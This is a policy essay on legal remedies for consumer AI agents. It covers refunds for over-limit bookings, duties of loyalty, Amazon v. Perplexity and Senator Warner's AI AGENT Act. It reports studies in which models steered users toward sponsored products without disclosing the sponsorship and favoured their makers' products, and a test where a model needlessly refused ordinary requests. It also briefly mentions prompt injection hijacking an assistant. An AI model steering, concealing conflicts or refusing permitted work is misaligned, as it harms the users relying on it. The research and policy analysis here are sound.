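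Few claims also weaken deterrence. The provider's $0.05 check saves it $2.70 only if every user who suffers an error recovers the money. If one in 100 does, the check saves the provider $0.027 and costs nearly twice as much. A provider that expects fewer than about one in 54 of these users to recover their money ($0.05 ÷ $2.70) would save money by skipping the check, even if the law is strict on paper.

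The law could require the deployer to refund any amount charged above a recorded limit within ten days, without a lawsuit, and let the deployer seek to recover the money from the developer afterwards. The signed credential shows a $600 limit and the card record shows a $900 payment, so there is little to dispute. Users could not invent a lower limit after the trip. An unsuitable room at $560 would still need a complaint or a small claim, because someone has to judge whether the assistant chose badly.

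## Making personal assistants act for their users

An automatic refund can compensate a user when a charge exceeds a recorded limit, but not when an assistant stays within the limit and favours its provider. Suppose the user allows $600 and the assistant finds two suitable hotels. One costs $480 and has better ratings, while the other costs $560 and pays the provider a 10% commission. If the assistant books the second, the user pays $80 more and the provider earns $56.

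A lower limit would not solve this, because the user would have had to know what a good room costs to set it at $480, and finding that out was part of the assistant's job. The user lacks the protection of a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to act in another's interest and without undisclosed conflicts. People who owe this duty, such as trustees and lawyers, are called fiduciaries.

### How online shops sway agents

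A shop can influence an agent even if the agent's provider has no stake in the sale. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop and had three AI models each make more than 3,700 product choices. They assigned positions and badges at random, so that better products would not get the best places. The table shows what happened to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

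| Model | With a "Sponsored" tag | With the shop's "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The models were less likely to choose products labelled as advertising and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed, though a shop could endorse whatever earns it the most. Position also affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Sellers pay for sponsorship partly to get better positions, so they may gain more from the placement than they lose from the tag.

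These models date from 2025. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that a low ranking makes AI agents less likely to inspect a product, but the effect is smaller than for human shoppers. Ranking affected the agents' final choices mainly when they used less reasoning. A deployer that limits reasoning to save money may therefore make its users easier to steer.

*CAVEAT* (2026), a set of simulated shopping sites for testing agents, includes other common tactics, such as discount badges and displayed prices that differ from what the buyer pays. An honest provider has good reason to fix an assistant that falls for these tactics, because falling for them makes its product worse. It has much less reason to stop the assistant from steering users toward purchases that earn the provider a commission.

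### When the provider does the steering

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The company's instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines that paid commissions. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsors at random to cancel out any preference for particular airlines.

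Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a second experiment, the customer asked for a specific unsponsored flight. The models stated no false facts, but when they mentioned a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

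The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were only following instructions, so the results do not show that real assistants steer their users, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. Both points are fair, and the 83% does not measure how often assistants actually steer users. The experiment does show how little a company would have to do to make a general-purpose model steer users toward sponsored options.

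Telling a model to be loyal may not reverse the effect. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often over 90% of the time.

A provider can also steer users through the questions its assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, had one model question a simulated shopper and a second model recommend a product without being told who the sponsor was. In 40 test cases with two products each, the second model recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. Telling the first model that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should remain helpful, did not change the rate. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and not the rival's raised the rate to 70%.

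In the hotel case, the assistant might ask whether the user cares more about a gym or free breakfast, knowing that the partner hotel has a gym and the better hotel is closer to the meeting. The user answers honestly, and the recommendation fits the answer. An AI judge reviewed 20 of Li's targeted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly worse for the shopper. The judge also noticed that the questions were one-sided. The size of the effect means little because the preferences were invented and all the products followed one template, but auditors should still check an assistant's questions as well as its choices.

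### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
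|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a much larger effect than placement. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant. The experiments show that a chatbot can redirect choices, but they don't show that the people it persuaded were worse off, because participants were about equally willing to give up their book for $1 in every condition. The hotel user's loss is easier to establish because the room cost more and had lower ratings.

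### Favouring the maker's own products

Models may also favour their developers without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling*, an online article, describes 750 runs in which programming agents wrote code that could use either Anthropic's or OpenAI's software toolkit. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) also finds that models favour their providers' products when writing code, and that this bias is stronger when they work as agents.

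Familiarity could explain much of this, since a developer probably trains its model on many examples of its own toolkit. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models also associated positive words with their own names and companies. When the researchers convinced a model that a rival had made it, the model preferred the rival instead. Whatever caused the bias, a user loses money if the maker's product is worse, so a loyalty rule should not require proof of intent.

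An auditor can test for bias by repeating the same booking and changing only which hotel pays a commission. Suppose the assistant picks a hotel in 60 of 200 trials when the hotel pays nothing, and in 100 of 200 when it pays a 10% commission. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor has to test the whole service, because Li's recommending model would have passed if tested alone.

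### Disclosing conflicts of interest

One remedy is to make the provider tell the user that the $560 hotel pays it $56. Disclosure is cheap, leaves the decision to the user, and does not require anyone to define a good hotel. The FTC's endorsement guidelines already call on companies to disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, though it is unclear how the FTC would apply them to AI agents.

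The results for the "Sponsored" labels are discouraging. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. An agent's users may never see the options it rejected, and if it books without asking, the disclosure comes after the purchase.

A more useful disclosure would show what the conflict might cost the user. The approval screen could list the $480 hotel beside the $560 one, with both ratings and both commissions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that a short user request for a comparison table cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold in open-source models and to zero in each OpenAI model tested. Few users would know to ask, so the law could make such a table the default. An auditor would still have to check whether the provider had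 chosen alternatives that make the sponsored option look good.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their August 2026 brief for Stanford HAI, want the law to govern how companies treat users as well as what they disclose. They propose at least four obligations for the developers and deployers of consumer agents:

- Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
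- Do not let the agent steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before actions in sensitive fields such as financial services.

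The ban on steering would cover the $560 booking, which costs the user 17% more for a hotel with lower ratings. The rule on data would apply even if the user loses nothing. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not this harms the client. Under the brief's proposal, a company that mines its users' purchases for competitive intelligence would breach it too.

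As with liability, the obligations fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that judges will create these obligations from existing common law. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions. The hotel user can give the assistant a task but does not control the company that decides how it ranks hotels.

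Congress would therefore have to pass a law. The brief's model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes those who run pension plans fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Similarly, a provider would owe a user loyalty only while its agent was acting for that user, and only within that task. It could still charge a high price for its own subscription.

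The great advantage of this remedy is that it protects users who never notice a conflict. Its main weakness is vagueness, since companies and courts could argue for years over what "materially undermine" means. The brief also recommends starting with healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, so the remedy might not at first cover the brief's own example of disloyalty, a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel.

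Users could not enforce the duty alone either. If a provider steers 10,000 bookings in this way, its users lose $800,000, but nobody loses more than $80 and few find out. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want action by regulators as well as private lawsuits. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would similarly ban agents that benefit their providers at users' expense.

### Writing the duties into the contract

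A provider could accept these duties today by promising them to its customers. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, written for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) recommends this approach because it does not depend on how courts classify AI agents.

Few companies seem eager to accept a duty of loyalty to their users. In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none did. The terms placed most of the risk on users through warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability, even for those who paid for a better plan. Anthropic, for example, limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or six months' fees. These terms covered general-purpose products, so a deployer that builds a booking assistant on one of them can still promise its own customers more.

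Companies that sell software to American law firms often accept such duties. Communications between lawyers and clients can lose their legal confidentiality if an outsider sees them, but courts have made exceptions for outsiders who work as the lawyer's agent. Software companies agree to act as limited agents and keep the data confidential because law firms could not otherwise use their products. Consumers have much less bargaining power, and most will never read the terms.

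Greenwood wants the contract to state duties that someone can check. The hotel assistant's provider could promise that commissions will not affect its recommendations, that it will disclose every commission, and that it will refund the difference if it breaks either promise. A separate file would hold the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. The promises must be part of the user agreement. If a company publishes a list of duties but leaves it out of its terms, Greenwood describes the company as "performing, not contracting".

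The three remedies work best together. A law could forbid providers to let commissions influence recommendations, so that careful providers do not lose business to less scrupulous ones. Contracts could add promises suited to each service, such as a refund of the $80. Disclosure would help users and auditors check that providers comply with both.

### Testing whether an assistant is loyal

Greenwood also tested whether a model would behave loyally if told its duties. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received the duties and a user's limits, then responded to requests in 47 scenarios, and a larger model judged each response. GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

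In all seven failures, the model needlessly refused a request. It declined to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic because its authority covered only purchases from certain sellers. It refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. An assistant this cautious would resist bribes but fail at many ordinary tasks, such as booking hotels. Greenwood concludes that builders have to tell an agent clearly what it should do, as well as what it must not do.

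The results provide little evidence about disloyalty. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and it only wrote replies, without tools or a real payment card. Greenwood chose the scenarios to test particular duties, so they do not represent ordinary use. Only three scenarios put the model in a conflict of interest that the test could score. It passed all three, but a model that failed half of such cases would still have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing all three.

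An earlier run had made the evidence look stronger because it recorded passes on conflicts of interest in scenarios that contained no such conflict. Greenwood later changed these to "not applicable". Greenwood's test was also easier than Wu and colleagues' in an important way. One scenario, for instance, mentions a 3% commission on televisions but does not ask the model to favour the brand that pays it.

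Better tests may come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project, a collaboration with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. The project plans a neutral service that would rate agents on both performance and loyalty, and the service could include tests in which only the commission changes.

A rating also needs a definition of loyalty. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants disagreed about whether an agent should merely do no harm or actively advance its user's interests. The $560 hotel might pass the "do no harm" standard, because it is a decent room within the limit, but it would fail the stricter one. Participants also discussed who could credibly certify loyal agents.

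### When users want something that is bad for them

Loyalty to a user could mean doing what the user asks or doing what is good for them. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies owe fiduciary duties when they design assistants to seem like trusted advisers. Erickson would have an assistant refuse to give advice on self-harm but provide information about vaping or gambling with a warning. The decision would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects anyone else.

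Suppose a user with large debts asks for a $590 suite. A loyal assistant could mention that a good room costs $480, then book the suite if the user still wants it. If it booked the cheaper room without permission, it would disobey a lawful instruction that mainly affects the user. Greenwood's results also suggest that a model with vague orders to protect its user may refuse too many requests.

A broad power to decide what is good for users would also give providers an excuse to steer them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Some wealthier travellers do prefer to pay more for a better airline, as View from the Wing suggests, but an assistant that suspects this can ask. The safer rule is to follow users' stated wishes within the law and get permission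 before acting on a guess about their interests.

### Keeping the user's secrets

An assistant that reads email to plan a trip may also learn that its user is ill or looking for a new job. The HAI brief's third obligation would stop the provider from using this information for advertising without consent, but the assistant can also reveal too much to sellers. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can learn about a shopper from how the shopper's agent describes their identity and preferences.

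In the hotel case, the most valuable secret is the $600 limit. A hotel that knew the limit, and knew that the user had to be in town on Thursday, could raise a $480 price to $590. Showing the hotel a credential that states the limit helps protect the user from responsibility for a $900 booking, but it also tells the hotel how much it can charge. The payment provider can solve this by keeping the limit private and telling the hotel only whether it approves a particular price.

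### Assistants that live on advertising

Many people will want a free assistant, so someone else has to pay for it. OpenAI has started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Amazon earns money from advertisers and from its own sales. Genasci Smith and colleagues say Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

Steering is a wasteful way to fund an assistant. If it affects one booking in four, at the prices in the example, it costs users an average of $20 per booking (0.25 × $80) but earns the provider only $14 (0.25 × $56). Both would be better off with honest recommendations and a fee of $17 per booking. But users would see the fee and not the $20 loss, so a "free" assistant that steers could take customers from an honest one that charges.

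A ban on all commissions would end this, but it might also end free services that many people value. A narrower rule could let hotels pay the provider a flat amount per booking. An equal percentage would still favor the more expensive room, because 10% of $560 is $8 more than 10% of $480. The provider could also pass commissions on to the user. The $560 room would then cost $504 after the rebate, which is still more than $480, and the provider would gain nothing by choosing it.

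The rules can also be less strict about ordinary advertising than about persuasion. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally had little more effect than a search engine. A provider could show labelled advertisements beside its assistant's recommendations, as long as the assistant did not argue for the advertised products or favour them because of payment.

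### Loyalty that harms other people

An assistant that is perfectly loyal to its user could be dangerous to other people. If the user demanded a room in a full hotel, the assistant might break into the reservation system and cancel a stranger's booking.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law, refusing illegal actions even when their principals order them. The proposal is mainly for high-stakes uses, such as government, and covers a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An official who wants to break the law usually needs help from other people, some of whom may refuse, and agents that obeyed illegal orders would remove that obstacle.

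Earlier proposals of this kind would have translated legal rules into computer code, which is practical for a speed limit but not for a concept like fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on current models' ability to read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law does with corporations. This differs from the HAI proposal but is compatible with it, because it would be easier to hold a deployer vicariously liable if the law recognised that its agent had breached a duty.

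One difficulty is that many laws, like the American hacking statute, require proof of intent or knowledge. A court could instead ask whether the same conduct would have been illegal for a person with the same information. The law is also often uncertain, and an agent that refused whenever it had doubts would repeat the failures in Greenwood's test. Limiting refusals to clear violations would reduce this problem but would let some illegal acts through.

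Unjust laws are a more serious concern. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a law-following assistant would refuse to help a dissident publish an article. Even in a democracy, assistants that enforced every minor rule would give the state more control than it has ever had through police and courts. This is a strong reason to restrict the requirement to serious crimes and violations of basic rights. Someone would also have to decide which country's law applies when a user in one country books a hotel in another.

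It is also uncertain whether developers can make agents follow the law reliably. Three of Greenwood's business scenarios tested whether the model would put the law before company policy. In one, a customer asked for a refund after 31 days. The company allowed refunds for only 30 days, but state law required 60. The model passed all three tests, but none of them involved a user who pressed it to break the law.

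Finally, O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would not prevent harm that is legal, such as the six hotel reservations. The provider could limit its assistant to one reservation per traveller per night, with little inconvenience to the user. Hotels can protect themselves by asking for a small deposit, but that would also inconvenience guests who book only one room.

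## Registering assistants and opening platforms to them

Even a perfectly loyal assistant can fail its user if websites block it. Suppose the better hotel, at $480, is available only through a large booking site that blocks outside assistants. The assistant books the $560 hotel elsewhere, and the user loses the same $80 as if the assistant had steered the booking to earn a commission.

The booking site may have good reasons for the block. It can't easily distinguish a careful assistant from a program trying stolen passwords, and it has to handle the complaints when a booking goes wrong. It may also have its own assistant to promote and earn money from hotels that pay for prominent placement. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters most, because a company that wanted to protect its advertising would probably cite security too.

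### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading test case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). About a year earlier, Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed but resumed using agents there when it released Comet.

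Amazon argued that agents would make shopping worse for its customers. SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon may have cared more about the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity similarly claimed on appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon has some reason to worry about its advertising, since a "Sponsored" tag made AI models slightly less likely to choose a product in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues.

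The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American hacking statute) and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer without authorization, so the courts had to decide whose permission counts and who is accessing the computer.

In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter customers' Amazon accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The court ruled that the customer's permission was not enough because Amazon had refused permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the order and cancelled it on 4 August.

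The appeals court focused on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which the court took to mean a person. It therefore treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one accessing Amazon. The court warned that a broader reading could make users criminally liable for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

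The judges limited their ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." If the hotel assistant contacted the booking site from its provider's data centre, a court might decide that the provider was accessing the site. The legality of the same booking could then depend on whose computer sent the request, even though this makes no difference to the user or the hotel.

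The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which the data company hiQ won a ruling under the hacking statute that allowed it to collect public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn then won its claim under its user agreement, obtaining a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

Amazon has taken the same route. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation could matter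 a great deal if the statement concerned how Comet reaches Amazon's site, because the August ruling depended on that. The case is not over, since the ruling lifted only a preliminary injunction.

Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon objected that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, and that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

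The notice that Muse's users saw on Amazon said that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The appeals court protected those customers from prosecution, but a platform can still close the account of a customer who breaks its contract terms.

### Why a safety certificate may not be enough

A certificate that an assistant is safe would remove one reason for blocking it. In a hypothetical example, a booking site earns $2 on each order before fraud and complaints, which cost it $0.10 an order for safe assistants and $5 for unsafe ones. If half of the orders come from unsafe assistants and the site can't tell which assistants are safe, the average cost is $2.55, so the site loses money and blocks them all. With a reliable certificate, it could admit only the safe assistants and earn $1.90 an order.

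Advertising changes the result. Suppose a person who books without an assistant causes no extra costs and brings in another $3 from advertisers, for a total of $5. The site would earn more by blocking even certified assistants if more than 38% of the users it turned away came back to book in person ($1.90 ÷ $5). Certification addresses the site's security problem but not its commercial motive for blocking assistants. If legislators want users to be able to bring their own assistants, they also have to create a right of access.

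### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act combines a right of access with registration and duties for assistants. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

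These details come from the June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner's office published. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version has the same main components, though some clauses may have changed.

**The right to delegate.** Users of a large platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post content and manage account settings for them. The user would have to give the agent express authority that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. The platform would have to maintain an interface that lets the agent act on the same terms as the user, with no greater access. If the platform offered its own agent, it would have to give competing agents a functionally equivalent interface.

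The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares this interface to a separate door for agents. A separate door helps a platform recognise an agent and revoke its access. But the firm notes that the bill does not cover agents that control the user's browser and act as the user, which is how Comet works. The bill would therefore leave the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity unresolved.

The duty to provide access would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The duty would cover retail, social media, personal finance and AI services, so ChatGPT might have to admit rival companies' agents. A small hotel could still block assistants from its website. The draft does not define "customer", so it is unclear whether a booking site should count everyone who compares prices or only those who book.

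**Registration.** A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used the interface. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply, and it or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office presents registration as a defence against apps like "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But a dishonest provider would sign such a declaration too, so the FTC should limit what a new agent can do until the evaluation is finished.

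**Certification.** The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically check whether agents meet them. The FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier could not belong to an agent provider or a large platform, or get most of its revenue from any one of them. This test of independence is weak because a certifier with only two clients, each paying half of its income, would pass. Financial auditors are often limited to 10% or 15% per client.

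### Duties that no contract can waive

Registered agents would owe their users a set of duties. Each of the following bookings would probably breach one of them.

| Duty | Breach in the hotel case | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Do not benefit at the user's expense | The assistant books the $560 hotel for the commission instead of the better one at $480 | A certifier or regulator that compares many bookings |
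| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | It pays $900 for a room | The user |
| Use personal data only for the task | The provider sells the travel dates to advertisers | Perhaps nobody, unless someone inspects the provider |
| Act with ordinary care and skill | It books a room in the wrong Portland when the calendar shows the right one | The user |
| Keep real-time records and show them on request | The user asks for the records and gets nothing | The user |
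| Do not pass authority on without permission | It hands the booking to a travel company's agent unasked | The booking site, if the credentials identify both agents |

The assistant would need the user's express, specific and revocable permission to pass authority to another company's agent, and that agent would have to owe the user the same duties. The clause is less clear about subagents that the same provider runs. If it does not cover them, a provider could split a task among dozens of its own agents without asking the user.

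Under Warner's draft, neither terms of service nor the user's consent could remove any of these duties. A user could not, for example, agree to behavioural advertising in return for a free assistant. The draft would override the usual disclaimers that Greenwood found in AI companies' terms. It is also stricter than the Stanford HAI proposal, which would let a provider use data for other purposes with the user's informed consent.

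A ban on waivers works well against those hidden in small print but less well when users know what they want. The draft prohibits the assistant from causing the user "reasonably foreseeable harm" or going against the user's directions. If a user with large debts asks it to book a $590 suite, it might breach the first duty by booking and the second by refusing. The law should let users accept a specific risk to themselves after a clear warning, but still stop providers from obtaining a general waiver in advance.

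### When a platform may refuse an agent

A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards, to the extent reasonably necessary to address a threat. It would have to file these standards with the FTC, which would publish them.

If a platform refused an agent under those standards, it would have to give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which would become public with sensitive details removed. The June draft gives the provider 14 days to fix the problem, though the number is in brackets, meaning it was still provisional. The platform could keep the agent out during that time. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence.

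The appeal has no deadline for a decision. A large provider could wait six months, but a start-up whose assistant depended on one booking site might go out of business first. A fixed period of perhaps 30 days, with access for low-risk actions in the meantime, would make the right of appeal more useful.

Platforms could also limit heavy use or charge for it. Senator Warner's office cites an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Any fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. That probably excludes compensation for lost advertising, so the site in the earlier example could recover its $0.10 cost but not the $3 in lost advertising. The site might respond by charging hotels more, which could raise prices for everyone.

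### What would happen to the steered booking

The $560 booking falls under the ban on benefiting at the user's expense, but the clause refers to benefits for the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software. The $56 commission goes to the software's provider. A court would probably apply the ban anyway, since it would otherwise have little effect, but Congress could easily add "or its provider".

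The commission alone would not be a breach. Senator Mark Warner's office says affiliate links might be acceptable as long as the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. The assistant could therefore earn a commission on the $480 hotel but could not choose the $560 hotel to earn one.

The user is unlikely to notice the breach, and asking for the records may not help, because the draft requires records of actions taken and the assistant took no action on the hotel it rejected. The booking site has no reason to complain about a more expensive sale. Detection therefore depends on the FTC, which must regularly assess compliance, and the certifiers, which could test whether commissions affect the agent's choices. Requiring records to include the main alternatives would give users a chance to discover the breach themselves.

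If the FTC found out, it could remove the provider from the register, which would shut its agents out of the interfaces of every large platform. It could also seek penalties under existing consumer protection law, which allows a maximum of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. A provider that steered 10,000 users would earn $560,000 in commissions and face a theoretical maximum penalty of over $500 million, though a court would probably order far less. With a $5 million penalty, steering would still be profitable on average if the provider expected less than about an 11% chance of being caught.

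The draft gives users no right to sue. They could complain to the FTC, but a refund of the $80 would depend on whether the FTC asked a court to order one. Removing an assistant from the register could also hurt honest users, who might lose it in the middle of a trip, so the FTC would need a way to let existing bookings continue.

### Who bears the loss, and when an agent binds its user

The $900 booking would breach the duty to follow directions, but the bill does not determine who pays the extra $300. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. The bill also leaves open when an agent can bind its user to a contract.

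Registration could even weaken the user's position. A booking site that receives a request through the official interface from a registered agent with a valid delegation has a good argument that it was entitled to rely on the request. The user can rebut this if the delegation shows the $600 limit, but many delegations will be vaguer. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than expected.

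The draft would have the FTC set up a working group to prevent agents' frauds and mistakes from harming businesses and the government, but the group's mandate leaves out consumers. Congress could fill the gap with a short rule that lets a platform enforce a transaction only within the scope shown in the delegation and requires the provider to refund any excess. The rule would not help when a request is vague, but it would give users a reason to set limits and platforms a reason to check them.

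### Competition law in the EU and the UK

European authorities could open platforms to assistants without creating a register of agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", normally companies whose platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers Amazon's marketplace and Booking.com. A gatekeeper must not rank its own services above similar ones from competitors, and users can authorise another company to receive their data from the platform continuously. The hotel assistant could use this right to retrieve the user's past bookings, but it is much less clear that a gatekeeper has to let the assistant make a new booking.

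General competition law may go further. In *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing to connect another company's app to a platform that it built for outside developers, even if the app could survive without that platform. The dominant company can justify refusing if the connection would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. An assistant's provider could use this reasoning against a booking site, but it would have to show that the site was dominant and had opened its platform to others.

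Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority write specific rules for a company it finds has "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave that status to Google in search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The authority can adapt such rules to agents more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, but it must investigate each company before imposing any.

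Competition law governs how platforms treat rivals but does little to make an assistant loyal to its user. For example, it could force a booking site to admit an assistant that favours hotels paying commission. The AI AGENT Act covers both platform access and loyalty in one system, but it requires a new register and much more work from the FTC.

### New ways in for attackers

Platforms are right that a compulsory interface gives attackers another way in, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists the size of this risk among the bill's open questions. The right to delegate includes account settings, so an attacker who tricked a registered assistant through prompt injection could use it to change a delivery address or a password.

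Without a separate interface, however, agents could still use platforms, because users can already share their passwords with an assistant. A separate interface is safer if it replaces password sharing, but it adds to the risk if assistants continue to log in as their users. The FTC could reduce the risk by using its power to set narrower scopes for particular fields. For example, it could let assistants book hotels but leave password changes to people.

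### Small firms and home-built agents

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, promises that start-ups will be able to compete with the largest technology companies "on equal terms". Certification could make that harder. If it cost $200,000 a year, a provider with five million users would pay $0.04 per user, while one with 5,000 would pay $40. Certification is voluntary in the draft, but platforms and customers may distrust an agent without it. A cheaper certificate for agents that handle only small, refundable purchases would make it easier for start-ups to compete without much risk.

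Competition between certifiers could lower their standards. The draft does not specify who chooses and pays them. If providers do, a certifier that fails fewer agents will attract more clients, and its certificate will create the same presumption of compliance as a stricter certifier's. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky securities paid for the ratings and could shop around for better ones. The FTC could assign certifiers to providers, retest a sample of certified agents, and stop recognising any certifier that missed too many violations, though the draft has no explicit procedure for withdrawing recognition.

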